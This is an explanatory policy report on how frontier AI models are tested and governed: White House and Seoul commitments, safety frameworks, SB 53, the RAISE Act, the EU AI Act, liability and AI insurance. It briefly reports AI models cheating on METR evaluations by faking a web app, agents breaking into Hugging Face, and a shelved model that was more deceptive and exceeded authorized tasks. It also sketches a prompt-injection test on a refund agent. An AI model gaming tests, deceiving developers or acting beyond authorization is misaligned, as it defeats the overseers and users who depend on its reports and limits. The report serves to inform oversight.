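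Developers do most of this testing themselves. Some also give access to outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the United States, a developer can generally choose its outside testers and how much access they get, much as a merchant chooses its payment card assessor.

### Why there is no agreed pass mark

The payment card industry has a list of flaws that should fail a shop, but nobody has an equivalent list for AI models.

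A dangerous ability is often also a useful one. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Testing the model alone is not enough to determine whether it is too risky to release, because that also depends on its safeguards, who can use it and what other models already offer.

Test results are also hard to interpret. A model that fails a task may succeed when given better tools or instructions, so a poor score doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. A good score can also mislead, because the model may have cheated. According to Arnold and Llerena, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, METR asked a model to update a web app, and the model built a fake version and took a screenshot of that.

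Each developer therefore writes its own thresholds, mostly in words rather than numbers. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that many companies' policies don't explicitly connect a model's abilities to the real-world harm those abilities could cause. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on work by the watchdog group the Midas Project, objects that the companies grade themselves against standards they wrote themselves.

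### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The first commitment was to have staff and outsiders red-team models for risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Others covered sharing information, reporting publicly on models and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its maker's safeguards.

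*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

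The average hides how much the result depends on the kind of promise.

| Indicator | Companies with sufficient public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Red-team all the risks the commitment names | 2 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |

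All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it scores the same as one that leaves them exposed. Companies have a good reason not to disclose their defenses, and only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. Several of the 11 companies do little or no model development, so they may have had few weights to protect.

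Some errors inflate scores instead. Eight companies got full marks on the four of 30 indicators that cover labeling AI-generated audio and images, although they made no models that produce either. A published document also doesn't prove that anyone follows it. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company did something else that undermined them. Meta, for example, got credit for working with child-protection groups while encryption on its platforms hid child abuse from detection. A company can therefore score high despite policy–practice decoupling.

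The study can't show that the commitments changed anything either. The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices were a better fit for the promises. It is similarly unclear whether CISA's Secure by Design pledge changed what its signers did.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

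In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, twenty companies made a more demanding promise, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes. The companies would assess their models before release, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a framework explaining how they would stay below those thresholds. If they could not reduce a risk enough, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". By late 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signers, had published no framework.

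A typical framework is a series of if-then rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, defines levels for abilities such as hacking. A model that reaches "High" needs special safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them before development continues. How strict the framework is depends on how it defines each level and who decides whether a model has reached it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterward whether it had kept them.

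The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the newest independent grades. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs. The table shows the four highest-ranked companies' grades in three of the six areas.

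| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Risk assessment, which includes testing | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |

The top three companies all did better at sharing information than at assessing risk, and four of the other five failed risk assessment. The reviewers also criticized who makes the decisions. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

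The institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and one reviewer runs Encode, an advocacy group that criticizes AI companies. The reviewers chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. A different panel might well give higher grades, but Stelling's team, working separately and with a different method, made the same criticisms of vague thresholds and weak audits.

### Pledges to pause

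The most valuable promise in a safety framework is to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, and companies have weakened that promise most. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges, and that some of the companies make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

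The argument for a conditional pledge is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful competitors set the pace of development. In the first section's model, the harm *H* that a pause avoids may be close to zero if another company releases a similar AI system a few months later, while the cost *c* could be the company's whole lead. Machine guards protect an employer's workers whatever its rivals do, but a pause is fully effective only if rivals pause too.

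That is a serious argument, but it applied just as well when the companies made the pledges. If a company feels free to continue whenever a rival is close, it will nearly always find one close enough. The index's reviewers called the changes a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic reverse its own. They also credited Anthropic's framework with a commitment to third-party audits. The company therefore promised more outside checking of its work while weakening its promises about how it would respond to a bad result.

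### When results and release plans conflicted

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but acknowledged that its wording was "ambiguous". The company had explained in the model's safety report when it thought the safeguards applied. Nobody has publicly settled the dispute, and perhaps nobody can, because OpenAI wrote, applied and interpreted the rule itself.

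The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question about the higher threshold. "It looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria for cybersecurity", Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Fortune (2026). If so, the framework required safeguards before development could continue. OpenAI later rated two released models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its own tests supported the rating. Those tests did not show whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

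The best example of a test changing a decision came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests. It had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

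Shelving a finished model is expensive, so OpenAI's decision is much stronger evidence than a published policy. It shows that at least one developer's internal tests can stop a release. But OpenAI shelved the model two months after the Hugging Face break-in, while California was investigating the company, so its managers may have been unusually careful that month. Outsiders learn about a shelved model only if the company or a journalist reveals it, so there may have been other cases, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

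### What the laws require

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had earlier vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill with liability provisions. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. The European Union had already included general-purpose models in its AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
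|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Computing operations used in training | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ |
| Main duties of the largest developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model | Much the same, and register with the state | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model |
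| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Two to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | A new state office and the attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

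California's deadlines and fines come from FPF's *California's SB 53*. New York's come from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The European compute threshold comes from Third Way. In California and New York, the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

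SB 53 doesn't tell companies which tests to run or what score a model must reach. It requires a company to publish a framework for how it tests for catastrophic harm and to follow that framework (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If the company changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), but this is a much weaker requirement than hiring an independent assessor for every model. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

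This design makes voluntary promises enforceable, which improves on the White House commitments. It also makes precise promises riskier for the company than vague ones. A developer that promises to "delay any model that completes this hacking task" breaks the law if it doesn't delay, but it could hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards." OpenAI's defense over GPT-5.3-Codex rested partly on ambiguous wording, and the law gives other companies a reason to keep some ambiguity in theirs.

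The European approach relies less on companies' own wording. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A developer can show compliance by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that follow it must have a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. They must also use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

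The fines differ even more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million in Europe, but $1 million for a violation in California. Delaying a release by a few weeks for proper testing could easily cost more than $1 million, so in the model *qF* would be too small to matter even if California caught every violation. A lawsuit by the state might worry a company more than the fine, especially one trying to reassure investors.

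### Who checks

The American laws are weakest at detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The law forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't pay them a share of the penalty as the False Claims Act does.

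State governments have also started late. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still building an AI accountability program in February 2026 (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, six weeks before the RAISE Act took effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). These teams will have to question companies whose engineers know far more than they do about the models.

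Incident reports were supposed to make up for some of this, but the Hugging Face break-in showed how little they cover. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and does so in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The break-in arguably met the first two conditions, but the third was doubtful because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California told journalists the incident fell below the threshold.

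In practice, a company has to tell the government about an event only once it knows the event shows a catastrophic risk, although the reports are meant to help the government find out about such risks. Europe's code asks signers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, and a break-in like this one would fit that category more easily. New York's reports will also be exempt from the state's public records law, so researchers may never be able to count them.

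In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a catastrophe but could also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

### Has testing changed since the laws applied?

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of how much developers test or how carefully. SB 53's supporters didn't expect it to raise standards directly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks for later policies. The law lets companies design their own practices and is meant to give the government the means to check their claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Two of the contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

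The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But the companies' frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker.

Reports on individual models may also appear sooner under SB 53. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report, including the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, before it releases a new frontier model, according to Brookings. GPT-5.3-Codex, released a month after the law took effect, came with its safety report. OpenAI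 usually did this before the law too, so a better test of the law will be whether companies that used to publish late now publish on time.

A report's date is also a poor guide to when the company ran the tests. The index's reviewers urged OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely, instead of afterward. For a model like the one that broke into Hugging Face, assessing those risks only by the public release date would be too late.

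Companies under the same state law have also moved in different directions. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Rankings are a crude measure, and the evidence covers only the law's first five months. Still, a law with a strong effect should have improved the weakest large developers most. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* offers an explanation. It found that the more modest proposals, which mirrored existing industry practice, became law, while the most demanding failed. Lipner made a similar point about the federal software attestation.

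### Deception claims and the FTC

Prosecutors have therefore used older powers. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company in November. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the break-in. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that he also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims. Neither accusation depends on whether the event met SB 53's definition of an incident.

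The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an inquiry that began that summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The FTC had announced no findings by early December.

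The inquiry matters for testing because the FTC can compare a company's internal test results with its public statements, which those who grade safety frameworks can't do. If a company promised careful testing and skipped it, that would be an ordinary deception case, like the one over Zoom's claims about encryption. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offense, so the pressure would come mainly from the order that follows.

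As with security statements, an easy way for companies to avoid a deception case is to promise less. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Trump administration was at the same time asking developers to follow a new self-regulatory safety framework. If companies make specific promises under that framework, the FTC could treat breaking one as deception, and the companies' lawyers will know this when they decide what to sign.

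### The fight over outside testing

Most current proposals would add the missing independent checker, and the main disagreements are over who it would be and what power it would have. In July 2026 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require the largest developers to hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit how they manage risk and to report to federal overseers (Weil 2026, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). Connecticut has enacted a smaller pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organizations, and certification by one would help a company in court.

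Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would typically select and pay the verifiers. Competition would then favor lenient verifiers, as it favored lenient credit rating agencies before the financial crisis. Supporters answer that the government could revoke lenient verifiers' licenses. Weil replies that a government able to judge leniency reliably would have less need for private verifiers. He would rather give the job to insurers. The payment card scans and Gujarat's old audits support his concern about leniency. But licensing could still help if a federal office repeated some of a verifier's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

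Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

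The court requirement would protect developers from an official who blocks a model for political reasons, which is a reasonable worry. But it would also require the government to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, and because the best tests can show only that a model has a dangerous ability, the power would probably go unused.

The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company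 was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

Expensive assessments can favor established firms, as small defense contractors found. Revenue thresholds like those in the state laws would spare most startups, and the waiting period would bind whichever company was furthest ahead, when Anthropic was one of the leaders in late 2026. But a large company can absorb the cost of mandatory outside testing more easily than a small rival just above the threshold, so Sacks's charge may be partly right on that point. Whether the tests would be any good is a separate question.

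California may act before Congress does. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors inside the major developers and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development as well as release. An auditor inside OpenAI could have watched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. No framework, transparency report or incident rule let an outsider do that.

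## Liability and insurance for AI developers

California can fine an AI developer at most $1 million for each violation of its testing law, but a lawsuit can cost far more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Fear of such a loss could persuade a company to test its models more carefully, if people harmed by a model can win in court and the company can pay them. An insurer that would have to cover the loss could also require testing, as cyber insurers required multi-factor login.

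### Whom victims can sue

In the United States, most people harmed by an AI system have to rely on ordinary law. In a negligence case, they must show that a company's failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. In a product liability case, they must show that the product was defective. Courts have not settled how much testing counts as reasonable care for an AI model, or how far product liability rules apply to a chatbot.

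Lawsuits over suicides may resolve some questions about AI developers' liability. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes suits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. In an earlier case, a federal judge in Florida ruled that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product for the purpose of claims about its design. The two sides later agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

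Liability has a reasonable chance of improving how developers test for chatbot conversations that contribute to suicide. The family usually knows which chatbot the person used, the conversations are on record, and a developer can have testers pose as suicidal users before release. Companies can still argue that something else caused the death, but if families start winning lawsuits, skipping those tests will become expensive.

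When a business builds a service on a developer's model, its customers usually sue the business. Air Canada, for example, lost 812 Canadian dollars over false information from its chatbot. The business can rarely pass such losses back to the developer. OpenAI's standard terms, for instance, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, so a firm that pays $12,000 a year could recover at most $12,000, even if the model's mistake cost it $1 million. The main exception is copyright, where several developers promise to cover their customers' legal costs. CSIS reports that even large companies accept these liability limits, because only a handful of developers sell the most capable models.

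People who never dealt with the developer have not agreed to any limit on its liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, consider the case for liability particularly strong when such people are harmed, because they cannot negotiate over the risk in advance. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It later asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defenses, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

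A stranger who is harmed also has to find out whose model caused the harm. Weil and Arnold expect this will usually be possible. Schwarcz and Wolff are less sure, because a criminal might use a model to find a software flaw and write malware without the victim ever learning that AI was involved. The Hugging Face case somewhat supports their doubts, since the public learned whose agents were responsible from OpenAI's own announcement.

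European victims face similar difficulties. British law mostly treats AI systems as services, not products, so an injured person has to prove negligence. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. That leaves EU victims with national laws and the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software but not purely financial losses.

### Proposals to assign liability more clearly

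California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have assigned liability for certain catastrophic harms more clearly to the developers of large models. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, described SB 53, which passed a year later, as "more focused on transparency". According to Schwarcz and Wolff, SB 53's $1 million limit on state penalties applies even when an incident kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Victims could still seek damages under ordinary law.

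Gabriel Weil, the law professor who objected to letting developers hire their own verifiers, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. A developer that ran the customary tests may owe nothing after a disaster under negligence law. Strict liability would make it owe the same amount whatever tests were customary, so it has a reason to run any extra test that costs less than the harm it prevents. The difference matters a great deal because the industry has few agreed tests.

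Strict liability could also make companies less afraid of written findings. A report of a failed test is damaging evidence when liability depends on whether the company was careless, but much less so when the company has to pay anyway. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026), a researcher at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI systems, adds that insurers would then concentrate on preventing harm instead of shifting blame. His main example is American workers' compensation. States made employers liable for injuries regardless of fault in the 1910s, insurers sent out safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed over those years, and Trout gives no comparison group, so the laws' share of the improvement is unknown.

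Critics usually object that stricter liability would invite too many lawsuits and discourage useful products. Weil and Arnold answer that companies can divide most losses among themselves by contract. They also argue that excessive litigation is least likely for extreme harms, which are rare and easy to recognize. Schwarcz and Wolff object because they doubt that stricter liability would make many AI systems safer. They argue that companies would buy insurance against it and insurers would not know what to require in return.

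### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A court cannot collect more than a company has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when a disaster could cost more than its assets, because no judgment could make it pay in full. If a disaster has a yearly probability *p* and would cause damage *D*, a company worth *V* can expect to lose only

*p* × min(*D*, *V*)

Suppose *p* is 1%, *D* is $100 billion and *V* is $10 billion. The expected harm to everyone is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is $100 million. A testing program that costs $300 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company only $50 million. A company that considered only its own losses would not pay for it. In the first section's model, the company's share of the harm, *s*, cannot exceed *V*/*D*, which is 0.1 here, however strict the law is.

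Weil proposes awarding extra damages in smaller cases. If a company's model causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, a court would charge the company for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the harm it caused. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But a judge or jury would have to estimate how close the incident came to catastrophe, which experts might dispute for years.

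Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure against, but that many AI startups might not. The startups' valuations have since changed a great deal. In the table, the 2025 valuations are Trout's, and the 2026 valuation comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

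| Company and date | Value | $20 billion as a share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2025 | about $6 billion | more than 300% |
| Anthropic, early 2025 | about $60 billion | 33% |
| xAI, March 2025 | $80 billion | 25% |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $300 billion | 7% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | 2% |

By this measure, the largest startups are no longer judgment-proof against a $20 billion claim. But a company's value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and a disaster that caused a $20 billion claim would lower their expectations. Larger disasters would still exceed any developer's assets. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic that costly, Anthropic's 2026 value would cover about 6% of the damage.

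Trout was surprised to find that this problem matters less than others. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI or xAI had to hold $20 billion in cash at all times, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently. He thinks their decisions are distorted more by the race for market share, overconfidence, and the fact that rivals benefit from any safety research a company pays for. The thought experiment only appeals to intuition, but Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing supports the point about competition. In it, the company warned that added safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

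### The insurance market in 2026

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for companies that can't pay the damages they owe, since the insurer has money to pay victims and a reason to prevent claims. But in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI. On April 23 The Information reported that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for such exclusions during the year. W.R. Berkley wanted to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose coverage because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint.

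An insurer may choose not to use an approved exclusion. AIG obtained the right to exclude generative AI but said it had no current plans to do so. By November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most affected businesses had not checked their cover.

Many other policies still do not mention AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes an AIUC report that found more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in policies never designed for them. AIUC sells dedicated cover, so it benefits if businesses worry about this. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risk. But a business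 whose policy does not mention AI may not know whether it has cover until a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Developers that face similar claims about chatbots may also have less cover than they expected.

Specialist insurers offer policies that explicitly cover AI, but the amounts are small compared with the losses that large developers face.

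| Cover or loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Most that Armilla, a specialist, will cover for one customer | $25 million |
| Most that AIUC will cover for one customer | $50 million |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks, as reported in October 2025 | up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
| Most insurance any company can buy, by Trout's estimate | under $20 billion |

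No newer figure for OpenAI's cover seems to be public. The clearest recent evidence is Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for the copyright settlement. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers are able to cover, and that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

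Insurers normally spread risk across many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. Thousands of businesses now use the same few AI models, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said that insurers could not afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The 2024 CrowdStrike outage showed that one flaw in ordinary software can also cause many losses at once.

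OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can help a firm set money aside, but it adds no independent check on the firm's testing because its managers work for the firm they would have to discipline.

The small limits also give outside insurers little influence over the largest developers. Losing a $1 million policy mattered to a manufacturer the size of International Control Services, but a $300 million policy is about 0.03% of Anthropic's 2026 value. A developer of that size would probably rather lose such a policy than delay an important model by a month.

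### How a specialist insurer tests an AI system

AIUC will insure an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its user's behalf, only if the agent is certified under a standard called AIUC-1. The vendor must first implement the standard's safeguards. Outside evaluators then test the agent, and they test it again every quarter. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC's founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of the model-testing nonprofit METR.

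To test a customer service agent that can issue refunds, a tester might send it an email containing a hidden instruction to refund every order, an attack known as prompt injection. The tester can repeat the attack thousands of times with different wording and count how often it succeeds. If each success would cost the vendor $200, an insurer can begin to estimate a price for coverage. Trout suggests that insurers could refuse to cover vendors that lack protection against this attack.

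Munich Re, a large German insurer, uses a narrower method. It agrees with a customer on a target for an AI system's accuracy or error rate, and pays if the system does worse. This works for a system with a measurable job, such as a mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated and now insures. Setting a target for avoiding harms such as helping terrorists would be much harder.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues that vendors adopt safeguards to get insurance, which they need to win contracts with large companies. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who wrote it, have a commercial interest in this argument. But their first named policyholder, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, is evidence that at least one vendor thought certification was worth having.

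Like a cyber insurer that scans its customers, AIUC has a financial reason to be strict. It also has a reason to be lenient, since it earns money only when customers pass certification and can buy cover. Some of its competitors do not bear the losses themselves. Armilla, for example, is a managing general agent, which sells and underwrites policies on behalf of other insurers. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether certified AI agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

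These policies mostly cover firms that deploy AI or sell products built with it. Testudo, another specialist, targets medium and large businesses that use generative AI. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a policy for American businesses that use AI agents to act for them (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). An evaluator who checks a refund agent learns little about whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. The model's developer would need a different test and a much larger policy.

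Deployers' insurers could still put indirect pressure on developers by charging less to deployers that use safer models. But many deployers have only a few developers to choose from, so a discount would change their choice only if insurers found large differences between models.

### Whether insurers could judge a developer's safety

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to repeat with AI what they did with cyber risk, protecting customers from lawsuits without making them safer. They argue this will happen because companies do not have to report most AI incidents, and because catastrophes such as a biological attack have no loss history. Most insurers also lack the experts to examine a complex model, and brokers and clients will press them to keep checks light. Beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming, experts do not agree on which safeguards work.

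Trout answers that every new risk lacks loss data, so the lack is weak evidence of how well insurers will eventually manage AI. Insurers can also test a working AI system by attacking it, cheaply and often, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. They already know what a copyright lawsuit or a public relations scandal costs.

Trout has the better argument for common failures, since a tester can make the refund agent fail many times in an afternoon. For a catastrophe, an insurer would also have to know how many people want to use a model for mass harm, how many would get past its safeguards and how much damage they would do. Red-teaming helps to estimate the second number, but neither it nor the growing record of ordinary losses helps with the other two. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249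 lawsuits in which the businesses that deploy AI barely appear.

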